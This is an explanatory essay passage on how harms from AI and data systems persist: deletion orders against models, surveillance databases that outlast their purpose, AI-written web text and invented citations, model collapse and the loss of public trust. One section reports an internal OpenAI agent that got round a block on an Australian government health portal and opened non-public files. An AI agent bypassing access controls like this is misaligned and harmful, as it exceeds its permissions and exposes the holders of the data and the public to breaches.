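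In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data, to destroy algorithms derived from that data (Gesser, Rubin and Gressel). The company had already gone bankrupt, so the order achieved little.

The 2021 settlement with Everalbum worked better. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The order required it to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. It also had to delete face embeddings, the lists of numbers that face recognition systems use to represent and compare faces (Weil). The company had 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms built with improperly obtained data, and in January 2022 it reported that it had done so (Mintz).

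That report came from the company, but it is better evidence than we have for most of the other cases. WW, the weight-loss company, and the education company Edmodo also agreed to delete models built on children's data. Amazon agreed to delete algorithms that its Ring subsidiary had derived from customers' videos, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted the broadest terms in December 2023, which required it to delete the photos and videos from its face recognition system and any "data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom" (Mintz (2024)). In 2024 the FTC made the antivirus company Avast delete algorithms derived from customers' browsing records.

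These orders remove the model, which a GDPR fine leaves in place. They also avoid the technical difficulty of unlearning, because nobody has to find one person's data inside a model that is deleted whole. But LexBlog points out that a large company can collect new data and rebuild a model within days or weeks. Also, none of these companies had published its weights, so the FTC never had to deal with private copies like those of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

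### Leaks that need no training

AI products can expose personal data without it entering a model's weights. In the summer of 2025, people found that Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations whose users had ticked a box to make them discoverable, some apparently without understanding what that meant. OpenAI withdrew the option and worked to remove the pages from search results, but by then a researcher had saved nearly 100,000 conversations.

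A court order can also prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete data. In 2025 an American court handling a copyright lawsuit made OpenAI preserve chat logs, including ones it would normally have deleted. According to CyberWerkSuite, a software company's blog, this requirement lasted until late September, and the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over about 20 million logs with identifying details removed. The court had a good reason to preserve evidence, but users who had deleted their chats couldn't stop OpenAI from keeping them.

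AI agents, which can act on websites as well as answer questions, can also take data directly from the organisations that hold it. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which had fewer safeguards than the company's public models, was researching Australian medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked its request, but the agent got round the block and opened non-public files.

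Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of past runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

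The portal held statistics about groups, not patients' records (BOL News). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached personal information, and the agency that runs the portal could repair the weakness. There was therefore no known harm to patients. Ordinary hackers have done far worse. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches, including one in 2022 at the insurer Medibank that exposed the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million people.

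The delay is more worrying, because if the files had contained patients' records, the patients would have gone almost three months without a warning. OpenAI found the breach only by searching billions of past runs, and the government had not noticed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the late notice, and the government has since set up a taskforce.

### Which data stops mattering

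Output filters are the most common remedy for data that is already in a model. They check each answer and block it if it contains something like a phone number or a certain name. The EDPB lists them among the measures that can reduce the risk, and a developer can apply one to all its users within hours. But a filter can't tell which person a name refers to. In late 2024 ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, which many people share. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also run it without a filter.

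Developers also retire old models. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users of the app could no longer extract whatever personal data it had memorised. Retiring a closed model works well if its replacement is trained on cleaner data. Pythia, an open model, can still be downloaded, and it still contains the email addresses it memorised.

The harm from contact details in a model shrinks over time, because people move house, change jobs and get new phone numbers. If one number in ten changed every year, only about a third of the numbers in a ten-year-old model would still reach the right person. A model that gives out an old address may therefore do little damage. People hiding from a violent former partner are an exception, because a few weeks of exposure can be enough for the partner to find them.

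Other data goes out of date slowly, if at all. An adult's face changes little from year to year, so an embedding made from an old photo may still identify the person years later in a shop or a police database. The person can't replace their face as they could a stolen password. A genome stays the same for life and also reveals information about parents, siblings and children, who may never have agreed to share anything. In 2023, hackers took information about some 6.9 million people from the DNA-testing company 23andMe, reaching many of them through relatives' accounts.

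A patient can't change a past HIV diagnosis or stay in a psychiatric hospital, and an employer who learns of it can't be made to forget it. Health records are also valuable for training medical AI. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) warns that models adapted to medical tasks often learn from sensitive patient records and can reproduce parts of them after release.

Developers have to protect this kind of data before or during training. Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering and anonymising it first, although a medical model can't learn much from records without their medical content. Another approach, *differential privacy*, limits how much any one record can influence the model, usually by clipping each record's effect and adding random noise. It uses the same inequality as unlearning but satisfies it in advance for every record, so the developer can honour one deletion request without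 changing the model.

The guarantee weakens when one person's data is repeated. If a patient's details appear in 50 records and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for each, the bound for the patient grows from $e^{0.1}$, about 1.1, to $e^{5}$, about 148, which gives the patient almost no protection. A hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's records as a single unit, but it must then add more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Nobody can do the same for the open web, where one person's details may appear on any number of pages under different spellings.

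## State surveillance systems that outlast their reasons

Companies that hold images of people's faces or their addresses can misuse the data or lose it to thieves. A government can use the same data to stop people in the street, deport them or imprison them. Governments also often keep powers they took for a temporary reason.

The best-known account of this habit is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs's history of how the US government grew through wars and the Great Depression. The government expanded suddenly in each crisis and shrank afterwards, but usually stayed larger than it would have been at its old rate of growth. This pattern is called the *ratchet*. Suppose a police force has 100 cameras and adds 10 a year. After an attack it quickly raises the number to 300, and four years later it has cut back to 200. Without the attack it would have had 140 by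 then, so the ratchet explains only 60 of the 100 added cameras.

Higgs thought that crises leave behind agencies and legal precedents, and also change what people will tolerate. People who have lived under new controls for a few years, and seen that elections still take place, find the controls less alarming. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) question whether any mechanism keeps emergency powers in place, and whether it would be bad if one did. Surveillance has at least one such mechanism.

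### How a database becomes a surveillance system

British police photograph the people they arrest. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, was unlawfully keeping photographs of people who were never convicted. Deleting them would have been tedious, but little other police work depended on the photographs.

Two years later, police added facial recognition to the national database that forces share. By mid-2016 it held more than 19 million of these custody photographs, and the software could search over 16 million of them. An old photograph could now identify someone in footage of a later crime, which gave officers a reason to keep all of them. In 2017 the government let people without convictions apply to have their photographs deleted, but didn't make forces delete them automatically. A minister said the next year that forces would have to delete them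 by hand and that the cost would be hard to justify. Police have since used custody photographs to build watch lists for live cameras.

Other systems grow similarly. Officials build a database for one purpose, and someone adds cameras and matching software that make it useful for other purposes. Legal powers and budgets follow. Agencies then reorganise their staff around the system, suppliers come to rely on the contracts, and officials find uses that nobody discussed at the start.

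A surveillance system is easiest to remove before anyone connects its records to matching software, because the agency can still collect less, set a deletion date or close the database without disrupting other work. Ending a camera trial is also fairly easy, since the agency can let the contract lapse, though the records behind the cameras remain. Once the budget and staff have changed to fit the system, the government has to pay for a replacement and win a political argument to remove it. If other bodies hold copies of the records, the government cannot recall them at all.

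### Evidence from China and its customers

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues measured several of these steps in China. They found news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and identified 28,023 between facial recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

The researchers then compared each prefecture, a unit of local government, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both, so the researchers made a second estimate using only the unrest that local weather helped to predict,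 and found a larger rise of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Working out whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder. Police buy more where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The team instead asked how strongly weather that favours protest raised unrest in places with different amounts of the technology:

$$\text{effect of weather on unrest} = 0.92 - 0.23 \times \text{AI stock}$$

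The AI stock is the number of standard deviations by which a prefecture's past security purchases exceed the average. The effect is 0.92 in an average prefecture and 0.69, a quarter smaller, in one with a stock one standard deviation higher. The margin of error for this reduction runs from almost zero to about a half. Buying cameras as well made the technology more effective, but cameras alone had no clear effect. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local government.

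The study also found signs of dependence. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and more of their new recruits worked at desks. Companies that won their first security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), David Yang, one of the economists on the study, attributes this to the huge amounts of surveillance data that police give these companies for developing their products. A city that cancelled such a contract couldn't take back what the supplier's models had learned from its residents' data.

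Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and protests there have continued. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, note that counts of public dissent rose as surveillance grew. They also argue that people who know the state is watching them may trust it less. Both findings could be right, because surveillance can prevent some protests while the total rises.

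Chinese companies also sell these systems abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China had the most, with 250, and the United States had 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such difference.

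These governments were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, though the lower estimate falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest in this way.

Elections became less fair in the countries that bought more surveillance systems during unrest, but the imports may not have been the cause, since a government that wants tighter control might both buy the systems and make elections less fair. Only one of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. If the imports made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The data are good evidence that governments expand surveillance in response to unrest, but they record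 only purchases, so they can't show whether governments cut it back afterwards.

Carrozza and colleagues worry most about countries that are still becoming authoritarian. China spent decades building networks of local officials and informants before it added AI, but other governments can now buy key parts of its system ready-made. They argue that once a government links a facial recognition network to national identity records, the network is difficult to remove even if that government loses power.

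### When records get new users

Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been near each other, in March 2020. A minister promised that the government would use it only to trace Covid-19 contacts. In January 2021, when almost four in five residents were using the app or a wearable version, another minister told parliament that the police could also demand the data under an existing law on criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. The minister who had made the promise admitted that he had overlooked the law.

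While investigating a death in Mainz in late 2021, German police obtained the details of 21 people from Luca, an app that restaurants used to register guests during the pandemic. Prosecutors later apologised because the police had no legal basis for obtaining the data.

Singapore's parliament soon limited police use of the contact-tracing data to serious crimes, and in 2023 the government said it had deleted the data, except for the records from the murder case. Deletion was easier than it has been for British custody photographs because one government held the data, the worst phase of the pandemic had passed, and the app normally deleted its records after 25 days, so police had never built up an archive they wanted to keep.

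Afghanistan had no such protection. American forces and the Afghan government recorded the faces, fingerprints and irises of millions of people, partly to identify insurgents. A separate system held about half a million records of Afghan soldiers and police, with details of their relatives and the elders who had vouched for them. The second system was meant to stop commanders from collecting pay for soldiers who didn't exist. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, they took over government offices and captured some of the handheld devices American troops had used to scan people.

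Outsiders know little about how often the Taliban have used these records, but former soldiers had good reason to fear the records, since a payroll database lists the people a new regime may want to find. In 2022 a German researcher paid $68 on eBay for one of the devices, which still held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people. It was last used near Kandahar in 2012.

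American agencies built these systems for ordinary security reasons, and the software did not involve advanced AI. A person whose records have passed to a hostile government can do little except hide or leave.

### The United States, Britain and Europe in 2025 and 2026

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its officers a phone app called Mobile Fortify in 2025. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches for a match in government databases, including border officers' photographs of travellers. The border agency says it deletes citizens' airport photographs within 12 hours, but the government keeps photographs from the app for 15 years, even those of citizens. In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois said officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

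ICE also sought records that other agencies had collected for other reasons. In 2025 the IRS agreed to help ICE find people who had been ordered to leave the country, and gave it about 47,000 addresses before a federal judge blocked the arrangement that November. An order to stop sharing doesn't remove the addresses already in ICE's files.

British police use live facial recognition more openly. Cameras on a van compare passers-by with a watch list, and the system deletes the face data of anyone who doesn't match. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and reported ten false alerts out of about 2,000. Some of those arrested were wanted for violent or sexual offences, so ending the programme would harm victims.

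The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its rules and carried on. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated law. Before it closed, ministers announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. The consultation could shape how police use the vans, but had much less chance of stopping the expansion.

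Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must pass a law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can seek approval up to 24 hours later. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser, and the Act doesn't apply to national security.

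In March 2025, soon after these limits took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and identify participants with facial recognition. Whether this breaks the EU ban on live facial recognition may depend on how soon police run the search, because a delayed search doesn't count as live. But a delayed search would deter people from marching about as much as a live one.

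Governments can replace a temporary reason for surveillance with another, as happened in France. A 2023 law allowed software to search security footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, but did not permit facial recognition. The law set this up as an experiment for the 2024 Olympics, due to end in March 2025. An official evaluation found mixed results, and the software had particular difficulty detecting abandoned objects. The government sought an extension anyway. After the Constitutional Council struck it down on procedural grounds, ministers put a new one in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

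### What reversals removed

Some reversals have worked. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain violated the right to privacy by keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people who were never convicted. A 2012 law required deletion, and police removed more than 1.7 million DNA profiles and destroyed over seven million samples. They kept the records of convicted people and gained limited powers to retain some others. The High Court's ruling on custody photographs rested on similar principles, but no comparable law followed, and millions of photographs remained. The difference suggests that a court judgment alone is often not enough, and that deleting records automatically works much better than making people apply for deletion.

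In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its agencies from using facial recognition. Within months it had to amend the ban so that staff could carry phones that unlock with a face. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had got round the ban by asking other forces to run at least five searches for them. The ban stopped the city's own searches but did not affect databases held by its neighbours.

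New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then loosened the ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 a newspaper revealed that officers had been receiving automatic alerts from a private camera network, apparently in breach of the city's rules, and the police chief suspended the alerts. Virginia barred most local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it again a year later if the software had scored at least 98 per cent in a federal accuracy test. Boston and Portland, Oregon, kept the bans they passed in 2020. Limits on surveillance can therefore last, but these bans covered only agencies under city or state control, and rising crime gave politicians a reason to relax them.

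Companies can reverse course too. Meta announced in November 2021 that it would shut down facial recognition on Facebook and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Deletion reduced what surveillance could do, because neither hackers nor governments could obtain the deleted templates. But Meta kept DeepFace, the software that had made the templates, and users' photographs stayed on the site, so it could make new ones.

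In 2024 Meta began using facial recognition again to detect scam adverts that show celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts. It said it would delete the face data after each comparison. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add facial recognition to its smart glasses so that wearers could identify people around them.

### Why better software doesn't solve the problem

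Most of these systems started with weak software. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the 2,470 facial recognition alerts South Wales Police received were wrong. Detroit's police chief estimated in 2020 that his force's facial recognition software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if officers relied on it alone. By then his force had wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. Both forces continued to use the technology.

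Surveillance can also do great harm with very simple rules, since the time a person loses in detention doesn't depend on how sophisticated the system was. In Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, police used an app that flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. Human Rights Watch discovered this in 2019 by reverse engineering the app.

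Correcting errors still helps people. If the Metropolitan Police's cameras had been as unreliable as those in Cardiff, officers would have stopped far more innocent people. Police learned to choose better settings partly by using the systems, as supporters of iterative deployment would expect. But police also used the more accurate systems more widely. Accuracy does not protect a protester whom police identify correctly, and greater accuracy would have made the Afghan records more dangerous to former soldiers.

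Agencies that depend on a system may resist correcting it. A British government test found that, at one setting, the software that searches custody photographs wrongly suggested a match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Police chiefs raised the threshold for a match in 2024 to reduce the bias. Forces complained because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, and the chiefs reversed the change. The government has since bought a new algorithm, which it says has no significant bias, and police can use it to search the same photographs.

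## Whether polluted information and lost public trust can recover

Nobody could find and delete all the text that AI has added to the web, whereas British police could delete every custody photograph they hold because they know where the files are. Web pages, encyclopedias, images and research papers form an *information commons*, a shared stock that people read and developers use to train new models. Anyone can add AI-written text to it without a label, and improving or retiring the model that wrote the text doesn't remove it.

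Text produced with AI isn't always harmful, since a chatbot may have tidied up a good research paper or translated a recipe correctly. The damage depends on how much of the new text is false and on whether people can still find and believe accurate text.

### How much AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that by August 2026 about 24 per cent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web roughly once a month.

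Researchers make such estimates with detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors make mistakes in both directions. The main one in this study wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed. In tests it caught only about 72 per cent of AI-written English text and 36 per cent of AI text in other languages. If a detector catches a share $s$ of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the human ones, the true share $\theta$ follows from the flagged share $q$:

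$$q = \theta s + (1-\theta) f \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the detector flags 27 per cent of English pages. If $s$ is 0.72 and $f$ is 0.045, the true share is about a third. The team's full model makes the same correction, but it combines two detectors and lets their error rates vary with the kind of page.

Estimates of how much of the web is written with AI depend heavily on method. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI in 10 per cent of English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and detector but put the figure for English at 33 per cent. The first study, from Pew Research Center, flagged only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, so it probably used a stricter cut-off, and it did not correct for the AI pages it missed. Visokay and colleagues also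 left out very short pages. These differences may not explain the whole gap, so the true share is uncertain by a factor of about three.

Both teams agree that the share is rising fast and that AI text is much rarer on government and university sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share there at about 6 per cent, against 29.5 per cent on .com sites. They also found less AI text on sites that other important sites link to, such as the Internet Archive, than on the sites of small businesses and local clubs.

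The share is higher among new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had written or helped to write 35 per cent of newly published websites by mid-2025. Pew also got 35 per cent for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that AI's share of new English articles has stayed at about half since early 2025. The figure comes from Graphite, a search marketing firm, which claims its detectors err less than 2 per cent of the time. If AI's share of all new pages had also levelled off, its share of the whole web would be growing more and more slowly. But Visokay and colleagues found that this growth sped up, from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year. Perhaps AI text is spreading fastest on pages that aren't articles,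 or people are using AI to rewrite old pages.

Encyclopedias contain less AI-generated text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* describes a 2024 test in which detectors flagged over 5 per cent of new English articles, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of older ones. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* covers articles from the programmes of Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics write for Wikipedia. A detector flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles written since 2022, or about 6 per cent.

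Detectors are less suited to research papers, because researchers often write a draft and ask a chatbot to polish it. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, counted words instead. They started from 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT appeared, and used word frequencies from 2018 to 2022 to predict how common those words would have been without AI.

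For example, they expected the word "these" in 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025 and found it in 50 per cent. Since a third of abstracts would have contained the word anyway, AI could only have added it to the rest. The share of AI-assisted abstracts is therefore at least

$$\frac{q-p}{1-p} = \frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33} \approx 0.25$$

where $p$ is the expected frequency and $q$ the observed one. By looking for any word from a large group, the team raised this minimum until it should be close to the true value. They concluded that 89 per cent of biomedical papers from that month showed signs of AI assistance. In simulations the method came within two percentage points of the right answer, but it can't tell AI editing from authors who have picked up the vocabulary by reading AI text.

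An older method, used in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), put the AI-assisted share of all papers in 2024 at just over 12 per cent, while Holzwarth and colleagues found 52 per cent in biomedicine. The older method counts only the surplus of papers containing certain words, so it misses AI-assisted papers without them. The 89 per cent figure includes papers in which AI was used in only one paragraph. In 255-word passages from methods sections, the share was 32 per cent. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that the change affects slightly more than a thousand words and leaves most scientific vocabulary unchanged.

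### How much of it is false

Three quarters of the Americans whom Dolezal and colleagues surveyed believed they were seeing more false information online as AI text spread. To test this, the researchers paid people to check factual claims from their sample of websites, and found no more false claims in months with more AI text. The AI-written sites did resemble each other more closely in meaning than the human-written ones, and their tone was about twice as positive.

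This is good evidence against a flood of plain falsehoods, but the researchers counted a claim as false only if checkers found evidence against it. Chatbots often invent details, and an invented detail about an obscure company would usually end up under "not enough evidence". *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles, of which a detector flagged about 9 per cent. The flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain invented claims.

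Wiki Education's staff read the 178 flagged articles and checked their sources. Only 7 per cent cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two thirds had sentences citing a real and relevant source that didn't contain the information. Readers would have to open the source to notice, and few do.

Invented citations in research papers are easier to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and gaps in the databases always leave some references unmatched, so the team counted only the excess over the failure rate before ChatGPT. They estimate 146,932 invented citations in 2025 across the four collections studied, assuming that the trend up to August continued. In August the rate was 0.27 per cent of references in biomedical journals and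 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a site for working papers in social science and law.

A study in *The Lancet*, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), identified 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers over about three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* study counted individual cases, which misses some, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess, which may include errors with other causes. The *Lancet* study still found that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

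Reviewers often miss invented citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where three to five experts had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 affected papers at three conferences on language technology, most of them from 2025. Zhao and colleagues found that when preprints with unmatched references later appeared in journals, 85 per cent of those references were still there.

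Invented references take a lot of work to correct. Journals can correct the papers, and software can find most of the suspect references, but someone has to check each one. Correcting the first paper also doesn't correct later papers whose authors copied the reference without looking it up.

### When models learn from models

AI text in the commons can also degrade models later trained on it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the first prominent account of this danger, which they called *model collapse*, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained its successor on the first model's output, and repeated this several times. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

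A simple case shows why it happens. Suppose real data follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and a modeller fits a curve to 100 samples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The modeller then draws 100 samples from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those alone, and so on. The estimated variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average a little too small:

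$$E[\hat\sigma^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent in each generation. After 100 generations, $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, of the original variance is left. Rare values disappear first, because a small sample seldom contains them and the next model is trained only on that sample. In language, the equivalents would be unusual phrases, minority opinions and facts about obscure places.

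In this set-up, each generation trains only on the last model's output, but the web keeps many of its old pages. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied to the first version of Shumailov's work by adding each model's output to the existing data, and found that the error stayed bounded.

The bell curve shows the difference. Let the modeller keep the original 100 samples and add 100 more in each generation. The new samples are half of the data in the second generation and a third in the third, and the loss of variance shrinks with the square of that fraction. It is 1 per cent at first, then 0.25, then 0.11. However long the process runs, the expected variance never falls below

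$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{100\,t^2}\right) \approx 0.984$$

or about 98.4 per cent of the original. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a similar contrast for linear regression, the fitting of straight-line relationships. The error grows without limit if new data replace the old, and stays bounded if they accumulate.

Researchers still disagree about how well keeping real data in the training mix protects against model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulating synthetic data alongside real data only delays it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, while *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome.

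Part of the dispute is over what "collapse" means. Some researchers use it for an error that stays bounded but is larger than it would have been with human text alone, and others reserve it for an error that keeps growing. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) gives a more useful summary, in which stability depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains and how the training set grows.

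The web also differs from all these experiments because people choose what to publish and developers choose what to train on. For example, DeepSeek's small models improved by learning from selected answers from R1. Models have kept improving while AI text grew from almost nothing to perhaps a quarter of the web. This makes sudden collapse unlikely, but because developers filter their training data, it doesn't prove that unfiltered web text is harmless. A slow loss of rare knowledge would also be hard to see in average test scores.

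### What cleaning can do

Old archives are the best-supported remedy for polluted information. Common Crawl has kept copies of the web since 2008, and anyone can download them. When Visokay and colleagues ran a strong commercial detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022, it flagged two as AI-generated. Later AI text can't contaminate those copies, so that part of our shared information isn't lost. But an archive from 2021 contains nothing about newer laws, medicines or events, and it gets less useful every year.

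Detectors can help with newer pages if the user tolerates errors. In a set of 1,000 English pages, a third of them AI-written, a detector with the error rates above would remove 240 of the 333 AI pages and about 30 of the 667 human ones. That would cut the AI share from 33 per cent to about 13. A developer cleaning billions of pages would probably accept losing those human pages.

The detector would be a poor way to judge a person, because humans wrote one in nine of the pages it flagged. In October 2026 the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Judging by eye is no safer. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) lists the signs people cite when they call a text AI-written, including dashes, bold type and groups of three. Human writers used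 all of these before AI did.

Wikipedia's editors have gone furthest with deletion. Since August 2025 they have been able to quickly delete an article that shows clear signs that nobody checked the AI's work, such as references that don't exist. English Wikipedia later banned AI-generated articles. According to techyes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban*, the ban has exceptions for basic copyediting and some translation, and includes a warning that style alone isn't enough reason to restrict an editor. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes how the nonprofit now uses a detector to pick out suspicious text, automatically emails the author, and has people treat the flag as a reason to check further.

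Wikipedia's cleanup of AI text seems to work reasonably well. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* puts the effect of AI on the encyclopedia at only about 1 per cent in certain categories, though such estimates miss text that editors have reworked. The cleanup depends on volunteers who care whether an article is true. Most of the web has no such volunteers, including the abandoned sites that developers still collect for training.

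Provenance marks are the least proven remedy. Some companies attach a signed record of origin to a picture or video, and others hide a watermark in AI output. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only one told viewers it was artificial. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to get around and suggest that people instead prove they wrote something. Someone running an open model can leave the watermark out. Marking new output also doesn't help identify the unmarked text already online.

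Cleaning polluted data can only recover what people wrote down. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to the others. Many of those people presumably asked a chatbot in private instead, which left no public discussion for later readers to use or later models to train on.

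### Why trust is easier to lose

Few readers can check what they read on the web for themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He and his colleagues asked 103 students how 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news affected trust much more than good news did.

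Slovic thought that this *asymmetry* had several causes. An accident is a definite event, while a year of safe operation is hardly news. People also find bad news more believable. Someone who distrusts an organisation tends to avoid it, and so never has the good experience that might change their mind. The only good news that had much effect on the students was that a board of local people had the legal power to shut the plant.

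Students' reactions to imaginary news can't show how long real distrust lasts. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) used news about genetically modified food in Britain to test the idea that trust is easier to lose than to gain. They found that supporters and opponents tended to give more weight to news that agreed with their existing views. The asymmetry therefore looks strongest among people who are undecided or already have doubts.

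Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues (2006) studied how trust recovers in a game where one player repeatedly entrusts money to another. Players who had been treated badly came to trust their partner again after a run of fair behaviour. If the partner had also lied to them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology. So a chatbot's mistakes may do less lasting damage to trust than a developer hiding them.

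### When people can call real evidence fake

AI can reduce trust in a recording even if nobody faked it. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can claim that a real video is artificial. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend*. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who says that someone cloned his voice in a recording of an unlawful order. The claim can help him even if the judges don't believe it, since proving that the recording is real may take the prosecution time and money.

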